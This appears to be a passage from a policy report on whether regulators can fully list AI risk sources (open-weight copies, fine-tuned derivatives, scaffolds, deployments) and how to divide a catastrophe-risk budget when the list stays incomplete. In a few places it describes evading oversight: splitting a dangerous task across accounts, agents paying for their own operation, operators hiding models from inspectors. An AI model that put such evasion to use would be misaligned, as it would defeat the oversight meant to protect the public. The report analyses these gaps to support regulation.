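The size of the most capable models makes copies of them somewhat easier for regulators to find. 华尔街见闻 reports that in the first seven months of 2026, the largest open-weight model Chinese laboratories released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, 2.78 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Running such a model at a useful speed requires expensive machines, which users will often rent from a cloud firm. The firm knows who is paying and might be able to tell what is running, so a regulator could probably find a good number of the copies of the largest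 models. It would miss those on privately owned machines or in uncooperative countries, and would find fewer as developers fitted the same abilities into smaller models.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

The difficulty of recalling copies matters more if open-weight models are nearly as capable as the best hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that proprietary models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind.

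Other estimates based on different data are similar. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face, reports a gap of two to five months. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. It also found that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would disappear in less than a year. This projection is fragile because open-weight developers may find it easier to catch up by using methods that others have already shown to work than to move ahead.

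The gap between open-weight models and the best models also varies widely by ability, which an overall figure doesn't show. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 74% for the best model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open-weight models scored below 10%. If dangerous biological work depends on similar skills, the gap there may be much longer than three months. Some kinds of hacking are close to ordinary software engineering, so regulators should expect a short gap for those.

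If the gap stays at 93 days, then by the end of December anyone could download a model roughly as capable as the best hosted model of late September. A regulator that approved a hosted model in January because its developer controlled access would have about three months before an equivalent model appeared without that control. Under a yearly risk budget, most of the frontier's progress during the year would therefore be available to download before the year ended.

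### Derivatives and copies against the four requirements

A regulator could come closest to a complete list for models whose weights have never left their developer. The developer knows which fine-tuned versions it has made and where it runs them, so the regulator can ask for a full account, check it against the computers in use and hold the developer to a share of the risk budget. The account would miss sources only if outsiders stole the weights or distilled the models.

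A risk budget needs a list of every source of risk, and the fine-tuned derivatives of open-weight models can't be fully listed. Hugging Face already has a long list of public models, but developers don't have to upload their models there or declare which model they started from. Copies are harder to list, because there isn't even a voluntary register of who holds them.

Counting each source only once is more achievable. Exact copies of a file have the same digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents, so a regulator can recognise them even under different names. Any change to the weights or format changes the fingerprint, and then the regulator has to compare the weights themselves. The regulator also needs a rule for counting adapters and merged models. For copies, listing each holder would make more sense than listing each file, because extra copies give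 the same person little further help, but the regulator would need to know who the holders are.

Neither a list of derivatives nor a list of copies would stay valid for a year. The number of public models grows by 2,500 a day, so a list of derivatives would be out of date before anyone had finished checking it, and copying a file takes minutes. A regulator could keep the lists accurate for longer by tracking only the families of the most capable models, but it would still have to watch for new parent models as developers released them.

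Derivatives and copies differ less than they might seem to in whether someone can answer for each entry. A derivative on Hugging Face is tied to an account, and the site can take the page down, but the account holder may use an invented name and live in another country. A copy at a cloud firm has a paying customer, but for a copy on a private computer there may be no one the regulator can identify, let alone hold to a share of the risk budget. The regulator's best chance to limit the risk from these copies is before the developer publishes the weights, when there is still only one company to deal with.

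## Whether scaffolds and downstream deployments can be listed

A model can become more capable, and more dangerous, without any change to its weights. In the simplest use of Heron, a chemist types a question and Heron returns an answer. Nothing happens in the laboratory unless the chemist acts on the answer.

A scaffold can run Heron in a loop to make it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. The scaffold sends Heron a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a search engine and a program for running code. Heron replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffold carries out the request, adds the result to Heron's input, and runs Heron again. After fifty rounds, Heron may have read a dozen papers, written a simulation and corrected its mistakes. If the tools include laboratory equipment, it may also have run an experiment.

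A larger scaffold runs many sessions of Heron at once, all using the same weights. One session divides the problem into parts, others work on the parts or check the results, and the scaffold passes messages between them.

In September 2026, OpenAI used a system of this kind to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, each able to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI gave no comparison with a single agent running the same model, so it is unclear how much using many agents contributed.

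A regulator would have found this system hard to describe in a list. During the work, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems and replaced the model with a version it had trained further, so an entry written on the first day would have been wrong by the fourth. The regulator would also have needed a rule for whether to count the agents as one source or 10,000. One entry makes more sense, since one company ran all the agents for one purpose.

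### How much the scaffold matters

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst scaffolds when Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, and by 14 points when he counted those runs as failures. The worst scaffold also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap, but this hardly matters for a risk budget because the model's weights were the same in every scaffold. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 differed by only 4 to 6 points.

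Results on software problems also vary with the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of them, depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was narrower, from 73.2% to 77.6%, though this comparison mixes two versions of the model. But Starace found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions. This contradicted Starace's prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds.

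Some of the reported gaps between scaffolds come from small tests. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold altered GPT-4o's result by four tasks out of 15, but the noise in a single run was about two tasks. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus did 20.5% better in its maker's scaffold, based on ten scenarios.

The scaffold can also change which model looks most capable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on a test of reproducing research and 0.151 on a test of web browsing. A regulator that used one scaffold to decide which models need the closest attention might therefore pick the wrong ones.

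These gains also weaken compute thresholds. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites earlier research on cheap improvements to finished models, such as tools, better prompts and scaffolds. Most raised test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many as much as a twentyfold increase. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold, could score like one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP.

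### Counting the combinations

Suppose people can choose from 20 models, 50 scaffolds and 200 sets of tools, and any combination works. They can make 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 configurations. A regulator that tested 100 a day would need about five and a half years to test them all. One new model would add 10,000 configurations, and one new set of tools would add 1,000.

The assumed figure of 200 sets of tools is low, since eight tools that a user can switch on and off separately already give 256. The figure also excludes differences in instructions, memory and permissions. If any two configurations can work together, there are about 20 billion pairs.

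Commercial products already offer much of this choice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nine of 30 prominent agents let users choose among models from different companies. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A user can create a new configuration in minutes, without writing code, by picking another model from a menu or connecting a mailbox.

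Most of the 200,000 configurations would be pointless or nearly identical, and a configuration that nobody uses adds no risk. A regulator would therefore do better to list deployments than possible configurations. But a deployment can change configuration without its entry on the list changing, so the regulator would have to keep reassessing it.

### Whether testing the model is enough

A regulator could leave scaffolds off the list if the worst-case tests suggested for derivatives also covered anything a scaffold could add. The argument for leaving them off is that most of the dangerous ability comes from the model. A scaffold that only repeats requests and passes on the results contains no knowledge of pathogens. There is also some evidence that scaffolds matter little for safety. Starace cites a study with 62,808 observations of six frontier models that found scaffolds had small effects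 on safety scores once the test format was the same. But those scores don't measure how much a model can accomplish, and a regulator needs an upper limit on that.

Current evaluations mostly provide lower limits on what AI systems can do. Starace notes that METR treats its measurements of how long a task these systems can complete as reasonable lower bounds, because a better scaffold might have got more out of the models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one test set-up unless it specifies how the testers tried to bring those capabilities out.

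An evaluator who tests a model in only one scaffold can miss many problems that the model could solve in others. *ReCreate* (2026) compares GPT-4o's results in five leading scaffolds on 300 software problems. The model solved 147 in the best scaffold and 184 across all five. Testing with only the best one would have missed 37 problems, or 20% of the combined total, and the model might have solved more in a sixth.

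Developers try to find the worst case. Stelling and colleagues quote a safety framework in which the developer promises to test models with fine-tuning, tools and several agents working together, using resources comparable to those of people who might misuse the models. They scored this commitment at 75%, but wanted to know what resources the developer assumes those people have.

That assumption is crucial, because an evaluation can at best establish what a model can do with a given amount of effort. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.3 million, which is too much for most criminals but affordable for a government. An evaluator might justifiably conclude that nobody could make a pathogen with Heron for less than $10,000 using today's scaffolds. That conclusion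 would no longer hold once prices fell or someone invented a better scaffold, and it would not cover scaffolds that combine Heron with other models.

The risk from an AI system depends on how it is deployed as well as what it can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that tests may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components found in real use, though it adds that these gaps create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden danger exists. A test may show that Heron can operate laboratory equipment, but only the chemical company knows whether a person has to approve each experiment. Staufer and colleagues found that just four of the 30 agents had safety reports about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

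Even with a reliable upper limit for each deployment, the regulator would still need to know how many deployments there are.

### What existing lists cover

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) started the AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents. For the current edition, which describes the market at the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues considered 95 candidates and included 30. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, suitable for many kinds of task and usable without programming skills. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Another website lists more than 600 agents and related products.

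These rules suit a study of how much developers disclose about their products. They would leave large gaps in a risk budget because they exclude agents that companies use only internally and agents built for a single field, such as chemistry. The index also lists products instead of deployments. For example, Microsoft's Copilot Studio is one entry, but its customers use it to build their own agents.

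The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which are mostly systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Act requires companies to register these systems before selling them, and public authorities to register their use of them. Private firms don't have to register their use, so one entry for a hiring product could cover thousands of employers. Systems that help run critical infrastructure go in national registers instead, and the public can't see the entries for policing and border control. A general-purpose agent that plans chemical experiments might not fall under any of the uses the Act lists.

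An agent identifier would be a code that websites and other agents could check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an identifier only establishes that an agent was involved in an activity, whereas registration can also establish who is legally responsible. It proposes recording each agent's function, operator, data access and degree of autonomy, and offering operators legal protections in return for registering. A hospital might register its agents to get those protections, but someone planning an attack would not.

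Governments have begun to consider registering AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report by an international group of researchers, describes Chinese guidance as calling for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and how it is deployed. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* says only that the government will "explore" such platforms. It also mentions filing requirements for agents in sensitive sectors, which could produce a more useful list for a risk budget if they covered the dangerous uses.

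Private registries already exist, but *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five designs and describes searching across them as future work. The same agent could appear in several registries or in none. Few agents are easy to recognise from outside. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that websites can use to verify them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

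Counting identifiers would also give the number of agents rather than the number of deployments. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that agent systems increasingly create agents for single tasks and then delete them, which makes lasting credentials impractical. If each of OpenAI's 10,000 agents had its own identifier, a regulator would need another record to show that they all belonged to one deployment.

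### What developers know about their customers

Developers and cloud firms that serve models over the internet have better information than any public list, because they know who pays for each account and can record its requests. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service alone grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year, according to Williams and colleagues. If a regulator had divided a risk budget of 1 in 10,000 equally among those 18,000 organisations, each share would have been 1 in 180 million. Any one organisation could also have had several deployments.

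Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of downstream developers, who modify other companies' models. They include individuals, academics, start-ups and multinational corporations, and some deliberately try to increase the risk. The definition covers anyone who adds a scaffold but not those who use a model unchanged, so the number of organisations with deployments must be larger. Kumar and Manning left downstream modifications out of their forecasts of how many models there will be.

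A developer's customer records often cover only its direct customers. Heron's developer knows the software firm that built the medical product, but may not know which hospitals bought it. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar division of knowledge. HubSpot, which sells tools for building agents, can't anticipate every use of them, and the businesses that use the tools can't inspect the underlying model. A regulator would have to combine records from several companies to describe one deployment. If the hospital's product sends some requests to Heron and others to a rival model, both developers will list the same product.

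### Hosted and self-run deployments

In a hosted deployment, every request to the model goes through servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can log requests and cut off customers. In a self-run deployment, the user runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, so the developer can't do either.

Many deployments are partly hosted. The scaffold may run on the user's computer, with access to files and passwords, and send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The developer sees the text that reaches the model, including any tool results the scaffold sends back, but not what else the scaffold does. Closing the account stops the agent until the user connects another model. Someone with harmful intentions could also make one dangerous deployment look like several ordinary ones by dividing a task into parts that each look harmless and sending them through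 different accounts or to different developers.

To list self-run deployments, a regulator first has to find each copy of the model, and internet scans miss copies kept offline. Finding a copy does not reveal what it is used for, and one copy can serve several deployments. It may also be unclear who is in charge of a deployment. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* mentions existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation.

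| Requirement for a closed list | Hosted deployments | Self-run deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Names every source | Partly met: developers know their direct customers, but often not those customers' customers | Not met: no one keeps a record of them |
| Counts no source twice | Possible if developers combine their records | Possible only for deployments that someone has found |
| Stays valid for the whole period | Only with constant updates, since users can change tools and models in minutes | Not met: users can make the same changes unobserved |
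| Has someone to hold to each share | Mostly met: there is an account holder, and the developer can cut off access | Met only where the operator comes forward or investigators find one |

Regulators could improve the list of hosted deployments by making each business report who uses its product and for what purpose. The software firm would name the hospitals that use its product, and Heron's developer could refuse to serve firms that did not report. Cloud firms could demand the same information from customers who run downloaded models on rented hardware, but this would not cover people who run them on their own machines.

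## Estimating the sources missing from a list

An incomplete list might be good enough for a risk budget if the regulator could estimate how much risk it leaves out. Many methods for studying incomplete lists instead estimate the number of missing entries, which can be a poor guide to the missing risk. Fifty unlisted deployments of Heron, each with a 1 in 100 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, would together use 0.5% of a budget of 1 in 10,000. One unlisted deployment with a 1 in 5,000 chance would use twice the budget.

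Software companies face the same problem when they decide whether to release a program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen.

### Counting what two searches miss

Capture–recapture, the method ecologists use to estimate fish populations by marking fish, can also estimate how many items are missing from lists. Suppose one inventory lists 40 AI models and another lists 50, with 25 in common. The second inventory includes 25 of the first one's 40 models, or 62.5%. If it also includes 62.5% of all models, there are 80 in total (40 × 50 / 25). The two inventories list 65 different models between them, so about 15 are on neither.

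This estimate assumes that the inventories are independent, meaning that being on one does not change a model's chance of being on the other. It also assumes that all models are equally likely to be found in a given search, and that none arrive or leave between the searches. If some models arrive and others leave, the estimate will be too high for either date. The estimate also depends on recognising when two entries describe the same model. If developers had renamed five of the 25 shared models and nobody noticed, the estimate would rise from 80 to 100.

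Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose 120 models exist but developers have announced only 80, and both inventories are random selections from those 80. The expected overlap would still be 25 models, so the estimate would still be 80, which is correct for announced models but leaves out the other 40. The number of models on neither inventory would be 55, not the 15 that the estimate implies.

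The error gets worse if both compilers tend to notice the same well-known models. They might then have 35 models in common instead of 25, and the estimate would fall to 57, which suggests that only two are missing.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of methods for finding gaps in large collections of facts, warns that the samples must come from the real world and not from the list under study. A regulator that drew two samples from Epoch AI's database would learn only the database's size. Even suitable data may not be enough, since the survey reports that related methods found the true number of missing entries for only five of the eight kinds of entry tested in Wikidata, a public collection of facts.

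With more than two lists, statisticians can allow for some dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) does this for deaths between 2014 and 2025. It sorts the sources for each recorded incident into international organisations, governments, humanitarian groups and the media. Journalists often repeat what governments announce, so the model allows the four groups to overlap more than independent ones would.

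They also estimated the missing deaths separately from the missing incidents:

| | Recorded | Estimated total (95% interval) | Proportion recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly incidents | 1,562 | 2,170–2,952 | 53–72% |
| Deaths | 25,712 | 31,922–41,413 | 62–81% |

The records cover a larger share of deaths than of incidents because large disasters attract more reports. Anyone who assumed that the missing incidents were as deadly as the recorded ones would therefore overestimate the missing deaths. For AI, the same assumption could lead to an underestimate, since people who run dangerous deployments have more reason to hide them. Zens and Sigman could also use the death tolls of recorded incidents to learn how severity affects reporting, but a regulator has no comparable record of catastrophes caused by listed AI sources.

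### The chance that the next incident comes from a new source

Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the probability that the next incident will come from an unseen source, rather than the number of unseen sources. If a regulator has traced 200 incidents and 30 of them came from sources that appear only once in the records, the next incident should have about a 15% chance of coming from a source it has not yet seen. This is because, if the regulator left out each of the 200 incidents in turn, the source of the omitted incident would be missing from the other 199 in 30 cases, or 15% of the time.

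The share of incidents that come from unseen sources is closer to what a budget needs than the number of those sources, because a source that causes many incidents counts for more than one that causes few. The share doesn't determine the number, since 15% of incidents could come from 30 unseen sources or 3,000. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing estimation to gaps in machine-learning data, mentions a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which ecologists use to estimate roughly the minimum number of species they have missed. If 30 sources appear once and 15 appear twice, the formula gives a minimum of about 30 unseen sources (30² / (2 × 15)).

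The Good–Turing estimate is conservative only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true figure averaged 7.7%. But the estimate was below the true figure in 43% of the trials, so a regulator that used it as an upper limit would have been wrong that often.

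*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin. Its upper limit on the probability of a new kind of failure has a 95% chance of holding at every check, so a developer can look at the results after each test and stop as soon as they are good enough. Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 kinds. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure.

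Their theory also includes a case in which testing never helps, because every failure is of a new kind. Incidents from short-lived AI agents could follow this pattern. If people create each agent for one task and then delete it, every incident will have a new source, and the Good–Turing estimate will stay at 100% however many incidents the regulator records.

Real incident records fit the method badly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the same estimate to study chatbot errors, says its guarantee requires independent samples from a single distribution. AI incidents reach the public mostly through the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its counts depend on who publishes and don't show how common incidents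 are. At best, the 15% would apply to the next publicised incident.

Duplicates can also lower the estimate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about an old incident can create a second entry. If this happened to ten of the 30 incidents from sources seen only once, the records would show 210 incidents and only 20 such sources. The estimate would fall from 15% to 9.5%, even though no new incident had occurred. The two databases also get too much of their information from the same places to serve as independent inventories for capture–recapture.

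### From incidents to catastrophes

No AI catastrophe of the kind the budget covers has happened, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from lesser incidents. But unseen sources may cause a much larger share of catastrophes than of ordinary incidents. If unseen sources cause 15% of incidents, and those incidents are ten times as likely as others to become catastrophes because the operators removed the safeguards, then unseen sources account for 64% of the catastrophic risk.

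Waiting for direct evidence that the risk is low enough would take too long. A regulator relying only on experience would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10,000, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

Small probabilities also need much more precise estimates. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the estimate is 15%, but it is 100 times the size of a 1 in 10,000 budget. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small relative error in estimating the total probability of unseen outcomes for every possible distribution, even with unlimited data. The proof only establishes a relative error of about 0.01%, so it doesn't show that estimates are bad in practice. But a regulator who wants such a guarantee must assume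 something about how common rare sources are.

Li and colleagues identify another limit for budgets based on expected harm. If an event too rare to show up in testing could do unlimited damage, no amount of sampling can establish an upper bound on the expected harm.

Near misses, in which something stopped a catastrophe at a late stage, provide more data. Suppose investigators find ten near misses in a year, and in each a single remaining safeguard prevented disaster. If that safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 a year, or 100 times a budget of 1 in 10,000. The regulator could discover that the risk exceeds the budget long before a catastrophe occurred, although it would need separate evidence about how often the last safeguard fails. Near misses are less useful for showing that the total risk is within the budget, because an operator may fail to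 notice one or decide not to report it.

Investigating near misses can also improve the list. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, describe how oil companies investigate near misses partly to turn unknown risks into documented ones. An AI regulator might similarly discover an unlisted deployment when it investigates how an attempted attack nearly succeeded.

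### How nuclear risk assessment handles omissions

After a 1970s study of reactor safety, critics objected that they could never trust such an analysis because it can list only finitely many of the infinitely many possible accident scenarios. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) agreed that the list is incomplete but denied that this was a reason not to build reactors, since the alternatives have unlisted risks too.

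One proposal is to add a category called "other" for every scenario nobody has thought of, and to give it a probability like the rest. Analysts would have added any scenario that had already happened to the list, so they always know that nothing in this category has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines how much this should change the category's probability.

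For example, an engineer might at first think it equally likely that unlisted scenarios cause an accident once in 100 years of a plant's operation or once in 10,000. The chance of a century without such an accident is 37% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. After an accident-free century, the engineer should reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 27%. Years of operation at many similar plants can be added together, so the evidence builds up quickly.

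Three years without an accident would reduce the probability only to 49%. AI regulators are closer to this position, because experience with older and less capable models is weak evidence about new ones. They could still put a number on "other", but it would mostly reflect what they believed beforehand. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as a degree of belief, so they would not consider this a misuse of it, but a budget that depends on such a number is only as reliable as the belief behind it.

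The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a different approach to sources of risk that nobody has thought of. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses "completeness uncertainty" to mean the uncertainty that arises when a risk model leaves out contributors to risk. Some omissions are known. For example, a plant's analysis might exclude earthquakes or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. The operator can then either extend the model or use a bounding analysis to show that even the worst credible outcome would add negligible risk. If the operator can't justify an omission, the Commission's staff may reject an application that relies on the model.

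A bounding analysis can't cover unknown omissions, because analysts have to know what to analyse. Drouin and colleagues leave these to other methods, such as safety margins, and also recommend monitoring and corrective action. The Commission's staff examine applications less closely when the calculated risk is about a tenth of the guideline or less.

The distinction also applies to AI. If a regulator knows that laboratories have unlisted experimental models, it could estimate from the laboratories' computing power how many could be running, and assume that each is as dangerous as the most capable known model without safeguards. This would give a rough upper limit on their combined risk. A stolen copy of a model is an unknown omission if nobody has noticed the theft, and the regulator could only hold back part of the budget in case such a copy exists.

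### What AI risk models do about unidentified risks

Recent work on AI risk models is better at describing known dangers than at allowing for unknown ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides the possible risks into distinct scenarios, then estimates how often each begins, how likely it is to run to completion and how much harm would result. Adding up these estimates would count any scenario left out of the model as zero.

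Even the scenarios in such a model are hard to quantify. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a lack of historical data, the difficulty of realistic testing and the way the steps of a scenario depend on one another. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still found that current methods could not capture the full magnitude of the risks. It added that researchers often build scenarios and estimate probabilities separately, which makes it hard to combine them into a coherent total.

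Campos and colleagues want developers to look for unknown risks through open-ended red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm without limiting themselves to a list of known dangers. Testers might find, for example, that a model that can read very long documents could learn dangerous biology from material a user supplies, even if its training data contained none. The developer would then revise its risk model and add to the list, but it would still need a figure for the risks the testers didn't find.

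Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied explicitly set out to discover new categories of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest that their red teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks".

Collman and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come closest to Kaplan and Garrick. They argue that developers should publish numerical estimates of the risk from all sources, including "unknown unknowns", even if the numbers are guesses. They expect honest figures to look unacceptable, because they believe disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence with current knowledge. Their proposal is useful even to people who don't share that belief, since outsiders can criticise a published guess and compare it with later events. But it would not be safe to treat the guess as a measurement of unlisted risk,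 especially if the developer that made it would benefit from a low figure.

### Which AI sources can be estimated

Estimation works best where inspectors can examine a random sample. Every public model on Hugging Face has a page, so a regulator can draw a sample in which each model is equally likely to be chosen. If a sample of 1,000 included five undeclared derivatives of Heron, the regulator would estimate that the site's 3.19 million models include about 16,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 5,000 to 37,000. It could then test some of the derivatives it found to estimate their risk, though it might miss a few very dangerous ones. Cloud firms could check random customer accounts for unlisted deployments in the same way.

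For large frontier models, a regulator could compare developers' reports with an inventory based on purchases of chips and electricity. These two sources would be more independent than lists compiled from announcements, since a company that fails to report a model still has to pay for the power. The estimate of how many models are missing would be uncertain because there are so few frontier models, but it could show that a search of the companies' records had missed some.

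Repeated internet scans could likewise help estimate how many copies of an open-weight model are reachable online, but not how many are on computers that never accept outside connections. Those copies can't appear in any scan, so they don't affect the overlap between scans or the number of copies seen only once. The estimate would be the same whether there were ten of them or 10,000.

Unlike fish, people who hide a source can also learn how inspectors search and adapt. If inspectors start checking cloud accounts, an operator can move a model to a private machine. A low estimate might then mean that there are fewer dangerous deployments, or only that operators have become better at hiding them.

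Counting hardware can put an upper limit on the number of hidden copies without anyone having to find them. If a regulator could account for all but 200 of the machines able to run the largest open-weight model, at most 200 hidden copies could be running at once, assuming one copy per machine. But the regulator would still have to assume how dangerous each copy was. For a model that fits on a home computer, the limit would be far too high to be useful.

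## Dividing a risk budget when the list stays open

A regulator that can only guess at what its list leaves out still has to divide the risk budget. It could hold part of the budget back, give each newcomer a smaller share than the last, or redivide the budget periodically. It could also count the risk from everything people make from a model against the original developer's share, or forbid anything that has no share. Each method lacks part of what a closed list would provide, and each has a drawback.

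### Holding part of the budget back

US regulators already hold back part of a total when they limit water pollution. Under the Clean Water Act, if a river is too polluted, the state must work out the "total maximum daily load", the most of a pollutant the river can take in and still meet the state's standards. The state divides this load among sources with permits, such as sewage plants, and diffuse sources, such as farm runoff. It also keeps a margin of safety and sometimes leaves room for growth. For a river that can absorb 100 kg of phosphorus a day, a state might allot 40 kg to sewage plants and 45 kg to farms and natural sources, keep 10 kg as the margin and save 5 kg for future sources.

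An AI regulator could likewise keep one reserve for sources it hasn't found and another for sources that don't exist yet. It should keep them separate, because otherwise every new model it approves would use up some of the reserve for the sources it hasn't found. With these reserves, the list doesn't have to name every source or stay valid for the whole budget period, as long as the risk from missing and future sources stays within the reserves.

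Growth uses up a reserve quickly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast, from 30 large models in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, amounts to a doubling about every 18 months. Suppose the regulator sets equal shares for the first 30 models, gives every newcomer the same share, and has a budget of 1 in 10,000 a year:

| Held back for growth | Share of each of the first 30 models | Models the budget can hold | Time until the reserve runs out |
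|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 600,000 | 60 | 1.5 years |
| 75% | 1 in 1.2 million | 120 | 3 years |
| 87.5% | 1 in 2.4 million | 240 | 4.5 years |

Each time the regulator halves the first models' shares, it gains only another 18 months.

After a reserve is used up, new sources have to wait for existing ones to cut back. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once gave a new copper mine a permit to discharge into Pinto Creek in Arizona, which already contained too much copper. The mining company had agreed to clean up an old mine upstream, but in 2007 a federal appeals court threw out the permit because the EPA had not put the existing polluters on a schedule that would bring the creek back within its limit. The Chesapeake Bay pollution budget, which dates from 2010, covers six states and Washington, D.C., and the EPA expects the states to offset any new pollution that has no allocation.

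These rules work for rivers because sampling the water shows the total pollutant load, whatever its source, so regulators can discover that their allowance for farms was too small. An AI regulator can't measure the total risk of catastrophe, so it would have to base the reserve on uncertain estimates of unlisted risk.

Even in water pollution, the allowance for diffuse sources is hard to enforce. The Clean Water Act doesn't require permits for most farm runoff, so a state can allot 45 kg to farms without being able to hold any farmer to a share of it. A reserve for copies of open-weight models held by strangers would have the same weakness.

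Still, a stated reserve is better than none, because critics can challenge the figure and near misses involving unlisted sources could show that it is too small.

### Shares that shrink with each arrival

A risk budget never runs out if each new source gets a small enough share. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., whose denominators are the squares of the whole numbers, approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, without exceeding it. If B is the budget and the nth source added to the list gets B × 6/(π²n²), the total stays within B however many sources are added.

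| Order of arrival | Part of the budget | Permitted yearly risk if B is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 61% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2nd | 15% | 1 in 66,000 |
| 10th | 0.6% | 1 in 1.6 million |
| 100th | 0.006% | 1 in 164 million |
| 165th | 0.002% | 1 in 448 million |

The first ten sources together receive 94% of the budget. If shares shrank more slowly, with the nth source receiving B/n, they would exceed the budget. The first two sources would receive 1.5 times the budget, and the first 165 would receive 5.7 times. Under any rule that works for an endless list, shares must eventually fall below any given level, because infinitely many shares of even one in a trillion would exceed any budget.

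The regulator can make the decline less abrupt by grouping new models by year. The first year's models might split half of the budget equally, the second year's a quarter, and so on. With 37 new models a year, each would get 1.4% of the budget in the first year, 0.7% in the second and 0.04% in the sixth.

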